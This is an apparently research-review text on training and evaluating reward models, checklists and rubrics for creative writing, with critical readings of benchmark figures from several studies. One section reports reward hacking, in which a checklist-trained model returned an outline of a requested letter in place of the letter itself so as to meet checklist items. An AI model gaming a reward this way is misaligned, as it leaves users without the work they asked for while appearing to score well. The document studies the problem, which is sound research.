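On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for those they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into 43,827 preference pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. Each vote shows that one reader liked a story as a whole. No reader had to compare the two stories in a pair, so the label depends entirely on the vote counts.

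Vote counts reflect timing as well as quality. A story posted within an hour of the prompt might collect 200 votes, while a better one posted the next day gets 40 because most readers have moved on. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes, and pairs in which the winner led by less than a quarter of its own votes.

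In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65 per cent of the time. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This keeps a reward model from succeeding just by favouring long stories. It may also discard some real preferences, since readers may like a longer story because its plot is better developed.

To test the cleaning, the researchers trained small reward models on less filtered pairs. A model trained on about 395,000 pairs selected without regard to posting time reached 65 per cent accuracy, and one trained on about a million pairs selected without regard to length reached 70 per cent. Both did worse than the model trained on the far smaller cleaned set. This is partly because the researchers had cleaned the test pairs in the same way, so learning to favour long stories did not improve a model's accuracy.

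The best reward model, which used the Bradley-Terry loss, agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of the test pairs. The best language-model judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 per cent, and small open models reached about 60. The researchers picked the best of several prompts for each family of judges. Some prompts listed qualities such as imagery and tension, while others asked which story would get more votes on Reddit. The five-point difference is a rough estimate of the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a trained model predicts and written criteria do not. Better criteria or a newer judge might narrow the difference.

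Models can therefore learn verdicts on whole stories to some extent, but these verdicts come from Reddit users, and an editor at a literary magazine might well choose differently. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, and that many losing stories were dry or confusing. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, and that people also vote for social reasons.

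The researchers also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain then compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model had ranked best 57 per cent of the time and the other story 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

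A lead of 57 to 41 is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. But it isn't directly comparable with the 78 per cent, because each Reddit label combines many votes, while each worker's choice is a single opinion. If the workers chose independently and every pair was equally hard, the majority choice of 11 workers would match the reward model's ranking on about 70 per cent of the pairs.

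### Pairs in which neither text has a mistake

In many preference pairs, only one response has an error, which is an easy clue to the better one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such clues in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, ranging from stories and poems to advertisements and meeting minutes. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of them for serious errors.

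Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts were similar enough in length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes the labels as separate scores for creativity, style and emotional resonance, but the scoring guide Ying and colleagues published specifies a single holistic score.

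Four standard reward models, which give each text a numerical score, averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy on these pairs, where guessing gives 50. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95 per cent that reward models reach on RewardBench, and conclude that ordinary training mainly teaches the models to detect errors.

That conclusion fits how developers collect preference data, since guidelines such as NVIDIA's put instruction-following and correctness first. A reward model can predict such labels well by detecting which response contains a mistake, but this teaches it little about how to choose between two responses without mistakes.

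The drop from 95 to 52.7 per cent overstates the effect of removing errors, because RewardBench also covers different subjects and kinds of text. Isolating that effect would require testing the same models on similar writing with the errors left in. In addition, one of the four models was built for mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. A third model scored 62.6 per cent on the English pairs, far above chance for 1,200 pairs.

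The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. Some genres have very few pairs. Chinese poetry probably has only 11, because nearly all the published accuracy percentages for it are multiples of one eleventh. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 18 to 82 per cent among the standard reward models.

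### Does it help to reason first?

Ying and colleagues report 81.8 per cent for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, and suggest that judging creative quality may require such a step. But the figure belongs to one model on the English pairs:

| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
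| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |

The six results average 64.6 per cent, which is still better than the standard reward models. However, the best and worst models in the table are the same size and both reason first, so something else must explain the 25-point gap between them in English. The researchers also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, which averaged 53.9 per cent. The ones designed to reason did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent on the English pairs.

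Reasoning made reward models less accurate on the Reddit stories. Fein and colleagues trained one set of models to name the better story and another to write an explanation first, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. The first set was 78 per cent accurate and the second 72 per cent. NVIDIA's 2024 reward models also lost accuracy when they had to explain before naming a winner. Reasoning may help when a model has learned from good reasons, but an explanation that another model wrote to fit a known verdict may not include the readers' reasons for their choice.

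### Preferences in writers' edits

An editor who rewrites a sentence shows which version she prefers without giving a score. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on preferences of this kind. Writers from creative-writing programmes edited 1,282 paragraphs by language models, making about eight changes to each, and the researchers treated every edited version as better than its draft.

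Edits have an advantage over ordinary pairs, in which the two texts may differ in dozens of ways and may both be poor. A draft and its edited version share their content and most of their wording, so they differ mainly where the writer wanted a change. Suppose a writer cuts "her heart was heavy with grief" from a scene that already shows a woman setting two places for dinner. A reward model trained on enough such cuts can learn to score needless explanation lower, even though nobody has written down that criterion.

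The data also include quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. A reward model that learned from both the pairs and the scores averaged 74.3 per cent on five test sets. With scores alone the figure was 73.4, and with pairs alone it was 67.7. The table compares the combined version with a commercial detector of AI-written text and two language-model judges, giving the percentage of pairs on which each chose the better text:

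| Test set | Texts | Trained on edits | AI detector | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and model | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | Human and model stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP | Model drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | Two model texts | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
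| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The average overstates the reward model's ability, because a model can succeed on Synthetic Mirror just by recognising which text a person wrote. The detector does this and scores 100 per cent. Without this set, the reward model averages 67.9 per cent and o3 averages 63.5 per cent.

The results also depend on who judged the texts. Experts judged the first four sets, and crowd workers judged the last, on which the reward model performed at chance. The LM Arena texts are also more varied than the training paragraphs, so the difference between expert and crowd taste may not fully explain that result. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on writers' edits will predict what the public likes.

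GPT-4o scored 7.5 per cent on Synthetic Mirror, meaning it nearly always preferred the model-written text, which shows a risk of replacing human judges with language models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for stories whose preference data come largely from votes by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, keeping only the cases where they agreed. Their agreement may reflect good judgement or a shared bias.

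Explanations helped here, unlike on the Reddit stories. A version based on Llama 3.1 rose from 57.6 to 70.2 per cent when its training pairs came with written reasons, and to 67.3 per cent when it had to produce the reasons itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasons in the training pairs, following examples by two professional writers.

### The test with nine professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A language model that had learned from the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text, with three writers judging each set.

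The revision with the highest reward had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 2.26 for the first draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting a revision with the reward model.

The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the two scores differed by more than a point. A single writer agreed with the reward model only 55 per cent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80 per cent when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore act only on large differences. The experiment did not test prolonged training against the reward, which gives a model many more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

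A follow-up analysis is less convincing evidence of quality. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students with a score of 7.5. After retraining, the reward model gave texts by award-winning authors a median of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for texts by language models working from short prompts. Because the researchers based the added scores on the writers' standing, and nobody had judged the paragraphs individually, the result partly shows that the model learned to recognise prize-winning prose.

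### Training on books instead of ratings

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) improved a model's prose without ratings or preference pairs. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the new passage should say.

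The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to write the original passage from the description. They left the passage that the writers had to imitate out of the training data. The human judgement in this training lay in the choice of authors and in the books themselves, because each author had decided which sentences to keep.

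The 28 writers then judged pairs of human and model passages without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. Another 131 lay readers judged the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a majority preferred the model's passage:

| Question and judges | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, experts | 17.3 | 62.2 |
| Better writing, lay readers | 56.0 | 68.9 |
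| Closer to the author's style, experts | 28.0 | 81.1 |
| Closer to the author's style, lay readers | 47.3 | 80.0 |

Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with the prompted models, but when the model was fine-tuned, they preferred its passage in 62.2 per cent. Lay readers chose the model's passage more often in both cases. However, one of these results, 56 per cent of 150 pairs, could easily be chance, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe it as no clear preference.

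The left column covers three models and 50 authors, while the right covers one model and 30 authors, so the two are not perfectly matched. The experts' 62.2 per cent is also only 56 of 90 pairs, so how far the fine-tuned model was ahead of the writers is uncertain. The rise from 17.3 per cent is still too large to dismiss.

The gain is in style more than invention. The instructions supplied the events of each passage, and a passage of 450 words has little room for plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice. A developer without ratings can therefore improve a model's sentences by choosing good examples, but the experiment does not show whether the same training would produce better stories.

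*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses 25,000 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, selected by their Reddit scores, so the examples reflect the voters' taste.

### How much experts and lay readers share

The experts in the imitation study agreed moderately to substantially on which passage was better written (kappas of 0.41 to 0.67), while lay readers agreed much less (0.07 to 0.22). In the study of the 14 yes-or-no creativity questions, a general gap between human and model stories could account for nearly all the experts' agreement, so the experts' agreement in the imitation study is worth checking for the same effect.

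Suppose each expert independently preferred the human passage with the same probability, p, in every pair. If the passages appeared in random order, the expected kappa would be

kappa = (2p − 1)²

If each expert independently preferred the human passage with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 0.735 for a majority of three to prefer it in 82.7 per cent of pairs. This gives a kappa of 0.22. For the fine-tuned model, the same calculation gives about 0.03. The experts' actual agreement was well above both figures, so they shared views about particular passages as well as a general preference for one source. A reward model could in principle learn those views from whole-text verdicts.

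The judges also gave reasons for their choices. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for them. Experts gave longer reasons and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, specific images and needless explanation. Two experts who compared the same two imitations of Annie Ernaux both objected that one imitation explained too much.

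Experts don't always apply the standards they profess. In an interview after the study, one writer said she had looked mainly for readability and worried that she might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. A holistic verdict lets the expert use any criterion, including one she would reject on reflection.

### Experts' reasoning in place of scores

If experts' reasons contain more information than their verdicts, a developer might train directly on the reasons. *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) does this with about 100 samples of an expert's reasoning about decisions in fiction, such as how a character should respond. The samples came from recorded conversations in which a questioner pressed the expert to explain steps she would otherwise have skipped. Each hour produced roughly 10 to 20 samples.

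They chose this method because they believe rubrics cannot capture creative quality. In their view, the qualities of a story depend on one another. For example, a character's psychology shapes the events, and the events affect the tone. A rubric that scores each quality separately and adds up the results leaves out these connections. It also fixes its criteria in advance, but a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated.

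The point about connections can be illustrated with the station poems. A closing question may strengthen a poem that has kept the reader in doubt and weaken one that has already explained everything. If c₁ records whether the poem creates doubt and c₂ whether it ends with a question, a weighted sum gives the question the same credit in both poems. To reward the combination, the formula needs another term:

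score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₁₂c₁c₂

Zou and Xu go further and claim that rubrics assume the qualities are statistically independent. But a developer can add up correlated scores. A weighted sum assumes only that meeting one criterion is worth the same whatever the other answers are. The objection therefore applies mainly to explicit aggregation. A developer could avoid the problem by adding a criterion for the combination, or by showing a judge all the criteria and asking for one overall score.

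Zou and Xu's other evidence against rubrics is their own failed attempt at one. Their rubric had six main qualities, each divided into two or three narrower ones, some of which were divided again. Annotators who felt that a paragraph did not work as a whole could not assign the fault to any single item. Zou and Xu blame the requirement to report each quality separately rather than the number of items, but they give no data from the attempt and did not try a shorter rubric.

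In a small test of the new method, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the samples and gave it 20 pairs of options for decisions in stories, with one option in each pair better than the other. They used the model's probabilities to calculate how much more strongly the story's context favoured the better option. The average rose from 14.37 to 23.94 after training, while a similar measure on 20 factual pairs did not improve.

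The one-sided p-value for the literary pairs was 0.041, so chance alone would produce a rise this large about 4 per cent of the time. But the researchers tested seven saved versions of the model on these pairs and reported the one with the best result. Only two of the seven versions had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither would stay below it after a standard correction for seven tests.

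However, the trained model assigned lower probabilities to 20 passages from published fiction than it had before training. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output, since the probabilities of factual texts also fell. But they argue elsewhere that a language model judges and writes with the same probabilities, so better judgement should automatically bring better writing. By that argument, the lower probabilities for published fiction are a bad sign.

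The study did not have people judge stories written by the model, or train a second model on rubric scores for comparison. It offers a cheap way to record an expert's reasoning, but no evidence yet that a model learns more from that reasoning than from a checklist.

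## Training models on checklists and rubrics

Other researchers have trained models on rubric scores and compared them with models trained on overall scores. The best evidence comes from everyday instructions, medicine and science, where people can more easily say what a good response must contain. Two projects from 2026 have since tried the approach on creative writing.

### From an instruction to a preference pair

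In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. They used a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

The simplest method is to have a large model write a checklist from the instruction alone, but the checklist may do little more than repeat the instruction. The researchers therefore had four smaller models respond to each instruction first. The large model then used these responses, which varied in quality, to list the ways a response could fail. It worded each item as a yes-or-no question and gave it an importance weight from 0 to 100.

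They then used the checklists to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. The smaller model writes two responses to an instruction.
2. The large model scores each response from 0 to 100 on each item. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the item's score.
3. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the program returns 0 or 100. The item's score is then the average of the program's result and the large model's score.
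4. A weighted average of the item scores gives each response a total.
5. The researchers keep the 40 per cent of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and label the response with the higher total as better.
6. Direct preference optimisation trains the smaller model on these pairs.

The items are yes-or-no questions, but the judge answers them with numbers. A response might get 70 for "Does the text have a logical flow of information?" Only the programs return a yes or no, so the method is closer to a set of attribute ratings than to a binary checklist.

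In one published example, a user requests a Spanish translation of a greeting. The checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. Without the checklist, the large model gave 100 both to a good translation and to a jumble of words from several languages. With it, the model gave the jumble 0. A program had passed the jumble, which shows the value of combining the program with the model. If the program checked only the language, the jumble would score 50 on that item, 0 on accuracy and 25 in total.

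The smaller model never receives the item scores. It learns only which response had the higher total.

### Results against reward models

The researchers also trained copies of the smaller model on labels from other sources. Two copies used labels from reward models, one from Skywork and the other from ArmoRM. For a third, the 72-billion-parameter judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. For a fourth, the same judge gave each response a single overall score from 0 to 100.

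Three of the benchmarks, IFEval, InfoBench and FollowBench, test whether responses meet stated requirements. IFEval concentrates on format, and InfoBench covers more open-ended requirements. The FollowBench figure is the percentage of cases in which a response meets every requirement. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers to ordinary requests. The Arena Hard figures below are corrected for style, and the AlpacaEval figures for length. The IFEval column averages four published scores.

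| Source of labels | IFEval | InfoBench | FollowBench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Ratings on four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Overall score, same judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
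| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist labels improved the model on all five benchmarks, and they gave the best results on the three that test stated requirements. But the Skywork reward model did better on the other two, and ArmoRM and the four fixed ratings also did better on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore claims more than the results support. The tests that favour checklists also resemble the checklist reward, because both measure whether a response meets a list of requirements.

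The gain on IFEval is only 1.3 points and may not be reliable, because scores on that test varied moderately between the trained models. The 72.6 for the four fixed ratings on FollowBench is doubtful because the five scores it summarises average 70.1, and three of them are identical to those of the overall-score version.

Replacing a reward model with a checklist changes both the judge and the unit being judged. The version with an overall score is a closer comparison, because it used the same judge, the same scale and almost the same prompt as the checklist version. On FollowBench, the checklist version scored 5 points higher. Some of that lead came from the programs, since without them the checklist version scored 73.8 and led by 3.5 points. Judging one item at a time may explain the remaining lead. But the checklists also listed what to look for, including faults the judge might otherwise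 have missed, and this could have helped even if the judge had given only one score.

The content of the checklists mattered. When the researchers used checklists written from the instruction alone, the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3. They did not train a version in which the judge answered only yes or no, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 0-to-100 scale helped.

The checklist scores were also less accurate than the reward models at picking the better response on most of RewardBench. On its reasoning questions, they were right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent for Skywork and 97.3 per cent for ArmoRM. As with NVIDIA's reward models, accuracy at comparing pairs of responses on a benchmark poorly predicted which labels would train the better chatbot.

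Grading all the responses with 25 scores per item took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per item preserved much of the benefit in less than half the time.

### An early case of reward hacking

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes gave an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For example, a user who asked for a letter of complaint might get a description of what the letter should cover. Such an overview can touch on every item in the checklist and still be useless to the user.

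As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. A response meets it by answering the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and in a tone that suits the context. They give no figures for how well this worked.

The added item breaks the researchers' rule that each item should cover a single, objective point. It combines two requirements, and the judge has to consider the whole response to answer it. The researchers therefore controlled a weakness of their checklists by restoring some holistic judgement.

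### Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores directly as rewards, without turning them into preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this case, and a judge gives each one a reward. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below:

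advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The researchers used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini the science criteria, both working from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses in one of five ways:

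| Reward | What the judge sees besides the prompt and response | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Generic criteria | Four criteria used for every prompt | Yes or no for each, weighted equally |
| Explicit aggregation | Criteria written for the prompt | Yes or no for each, weighted by importance |
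| Implicit aggregation | Criteria written for the prompt | One rating from 1 to 10 |

Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with the direct rating, it improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 is a gain of 30 per cent. The generic criteria did poorly. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because the criteria missed the requirements of particular prompts and the mistakes common in responses to them.

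A smaller experiment helps to explain the improvement. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In every case, the judge gave one rating from 1 to 10:

| What the judge saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
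| Criteria written by people | 34.8 |

All five rows use the same unit, scale and judge, and differ only in the information given to the judge. This change alone raised the score from 23.9 to 32.0 when the criteria came from a model that had not seen a reference answer. The result is strong evidence for showing a judge specific criteria, but not for using yes-or-no answers, because the judge still gave a holistic rating.

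Part of the improvement may be specific to HealthBench, which scores responses against criteria and so resembles a criteria-based reward more closely than a direct rating. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a model could gain by learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. Neither problem affects GPQA-Diamond in the same way, and the gain there was much smaller.

The benefit also varied with the judge. When the researchers repeated the medical training with four different judges, giving the judge a rubric raised the trained model's score by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, perhaps because a weaker model is less able to work out on its own what a good medical answer should contain.

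### One informed rating or a weighted sum

Explicit and implicit aggregation used the same judge and criteria but differed in the unit scored, the scale and the method of aggregation, so the comparison cannot show which difference gave implicit aggregation its advantage.

One plausible reason is that a weighted sum gives credit for a response's minor parts even when a major part is dangerously wrong. One rubric in the medical data concerns a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The usual formula puts his bicarbonate need at 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky.

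Suppose a response recommends the full 780 in those four hours. It could still pass the items on the formula (weight 1.0), the worked calculation (0.7), the patient's details (0.7) and the meaning of his test result (0.3). With these weights, which Gunjal and colleagues used, the response scores 2.7 out of 5.3, a reward of about 0.51. A judge that rates the whole response could give it 1 out of 10.

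An overall rating can also reflect how well a response meets a criterion, how the criteria work together, and faults that no criterion mentions. Finer resolution is a less likely explanation, because a rating from 1 to 10 has only ten values, while the seven weighted items in the acidosis rubric can produce dozens.

Poor weights could be another reason, since the researchers set them by hand and describe fixed weighted sums as brittle. But in a separate test, labelling the criteria by importance did not seem to help much, as the HealthBench score was 38.8 after training without the labels and 37.2 with them. The difference may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2 in one comparison and 35.9 in another.

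Gunjal and colleagues let developers choose between explicit and implicit aggregation, because explicit weights are easier to inspect and adjust. Their preference for implicit aggregation is based on results from one base model and one set of weights, so the ranking may not hold with other models or weights.

### Graded criteria for writing

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) applied rubric rewards to open-ended writing. To build a rubric for each request, Qwen3-32B proposed 15 to 20 qualities to assess, merged them into 5 to 8 criteria, and then described several levels of performance for each criterion. Every level covers two points, so a criterion with five levels is scored from 1 to 10 and one with eight levels from 1 to 16.

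The reward is the number of points a text earns divided by the maximum:

reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / (max₁ + max₂ + … + maxₖ)

Each s is the score on one criterion. Because a criterion's maximum score depends on its number of levels, a criterion with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, whether or not it matters more to a reader.

Zhao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in two stages. In the first, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote five texts for each of 15,000 requests, and the smaller models learned to imitate the text with the highest rubric score for each request. In the second, the smaller models wrote eight texts for each of about 4,000 further requests, and reinforcement learning favoured the texts that scored above the average for their request.

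The model that writes the text also receives the rubric. During training, the researchers attached the rubric to the request. For new requests, another small model writes one, so a request for a eulogy comes with a list of what a good eulogy should contain.

On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests in six fields, the smaller model improved from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger from 0.713 to 0.871. A language model trained for this benchmark gave the scores. The results for the smaller model show how much each stage contributed:

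| Training | All fields | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation with rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation with rubrics, then rubric rewards | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Rubric rewards account for 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182, or about a quarter, and for about a third of the gain in literature and art. Most of the total gain came earlier, from imitation, which combined examples chosen by rubric with access to the rubric before writing.

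Criteria can improve a model's answers without any training. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its own drafts using criteria from Zhao and colleagues' rubric-writing model, it scored 0.864, compared with 0.796 for its ordinary answers. The original Qwen models had no rubrics during testing, so comparing the trained models with them exaggerates what the trained models learned.

The way the rubrics were built made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step, the final score was 0.766 instead of 0.863. This comparison changes both the content of the criteria and, as a result, the examples chosen for imitation. The researchers did not train a version on yes-or-no items or on an overall rating, so none of their experiments isolates the effect of the unit, scale, judge or aggregation.

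Four experts scored unlabelled texts, and the average rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. The experts used the benchmark's own criteria and scale, so their scores confirm that the texts meet those criteria better, but not that the experts would rather read them. The published human scores also combine all six fields. Zhao and colleagues give separate results for three language-model judges, and literature and art was the weakest field for both trained models with each judge.

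### Introducing one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, which compared stories instead of scoring them. They reasoned that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. To check this, they had the model write several stories for a prompt and pick its favourite. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to the model's single drafts more than half the time.

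Training begins with one criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. After every 100 steps the researchers add another, until there are 13. They chose 100 steps because training on a single criterion for longer began to lower overall quality. The list covers plot, character, tension and other elements of craft, and ends with originality.

At each step, the model writes eight stories for a prompt. The judge compares them in pairs on each criterion introduced so far, and a story's win rate is the share of the other seven that it beats. The newest criterion gets half the weight:

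reward = ½ × (win rate on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average win rate on the earlier criteria)

A story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and an average of three on the earlier ones, gets a reward of about 0.57. The average reward within a group is always 0.5, because every win for one story is a loss for another. So the model can't raise every reward at once by finding a trick that impresses the judge, although a story that uses the trick can still beat one that doesn't.

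Motwani and colleagues trained four versions that separate the use of comparisons from the gradual introduction of criteria. The first two columns of results give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to the original model's. The last column is GPT-5.2's score on another benchmark, LechMazur, where the original model scored 77.0:

| Judge's verdict | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
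|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | All at once | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Score | Introduced one at a time | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Choice between two stories | All at once | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Choice between two stories | Introduced one at a time | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

Replacing scores with choices improved every result, whether the criteria came all at once or one at a time. This is the clearest test of the response scale in these training experiments, because the model, the judge and the criteria stayed the same. The results favour comparison over scoring, but the experiment didn't test yes-or-no answers about a single story.

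Introducing the criteria one at a time made little difference by these measures. This method has the judge consider each criterion separately and also shifts the weights during training. The largest gain, from 69.6 to 73.9, comes from a test with only 40 pairs of stories and a sampling error of about seven points. Three random orders of the criteria scored 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 on the same test, so the researchers' progression from basic to advanced craft was not necessary.

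The gradual approach kept the model's writing more varied. Randomness in its word choices stayed at 93 per cent of its starting level, compared with 73 per cent for training on one score for the whole rubric. The full method also had a higher reported Elo rating on Creative Writing v3, 1577 against 1195 for choices made with all the criteria at once. These ratings are hard to interpret, because on the usual Elo scale a lead of 577 points over the original model would mean winning about 97 per cent of comparisons, but the trained model won 69.3 per cent.

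The choice of format can reverse the same judge's verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the fully trained model's stories 59.2 per cent of the time when it compared stories directly, but scored them slightly lower than the original model's when it used a rubric (40.0 versus 40.8 out of 100).

### What separate verdicts can reveal

Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical argument for judging one criterion at a time. Let Δ be one story's lead over another in, say, originality. If the judge considers only originality, the probability that it prefers the first story is

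P = σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function and β measures how sensitive the judge is to differences. If the judge considers everything, the probability becomes

P = σ(β(αΔ + Z))

where α is the weight of originality in the overall verdict and Z is the weighted lead in everything else. When the stories are closely matched, an overall verdict carries only α² times as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is 1/169.

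The argument shows that an overall verdict reveals little about any one quality. But a developer who wants better stories also needs to know which story is better overall, and separate verdicts on each quality have no such advantage over repeated overall verdicts for that purpose. Under the same assumptions, a single overall verdict estimates the overall lead with a variance of 4/β². One verdict on each of 13 criteria reduces the variance to 4/(13β²), but so do 13 independent overall verdicts. In practice, repeated overall verdicts from one model will tend to share the same mistakes, so asking about different criteria may still be worthwhile.

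### Human readers and health questions

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the fully trained model and the other from the original model. They chose the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. If every comparison produced a winner, that level of agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53, which suggests that the annotators shared views about particular stories as well as a general preference for the trained model.

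This is better evidence of craft than the expert scores for Writer-R1, because the annotators said which story was better overall. They also judged each pair on six narrower qualities, which may have influenced the overall choice. The stories were limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and the original model was small. The full method's reported win rate of 71.4 per cent against training on one score for the whole rubric comes from GPT-5.2, not from people.

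On HealthBench, the pattern was different. Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and appropriate uncertainty, and measured improvement over the original model. The second column covers a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had checked:

| Training reward | HealthBench | Checked subset |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole rubric | 8.26% | 7.53% |
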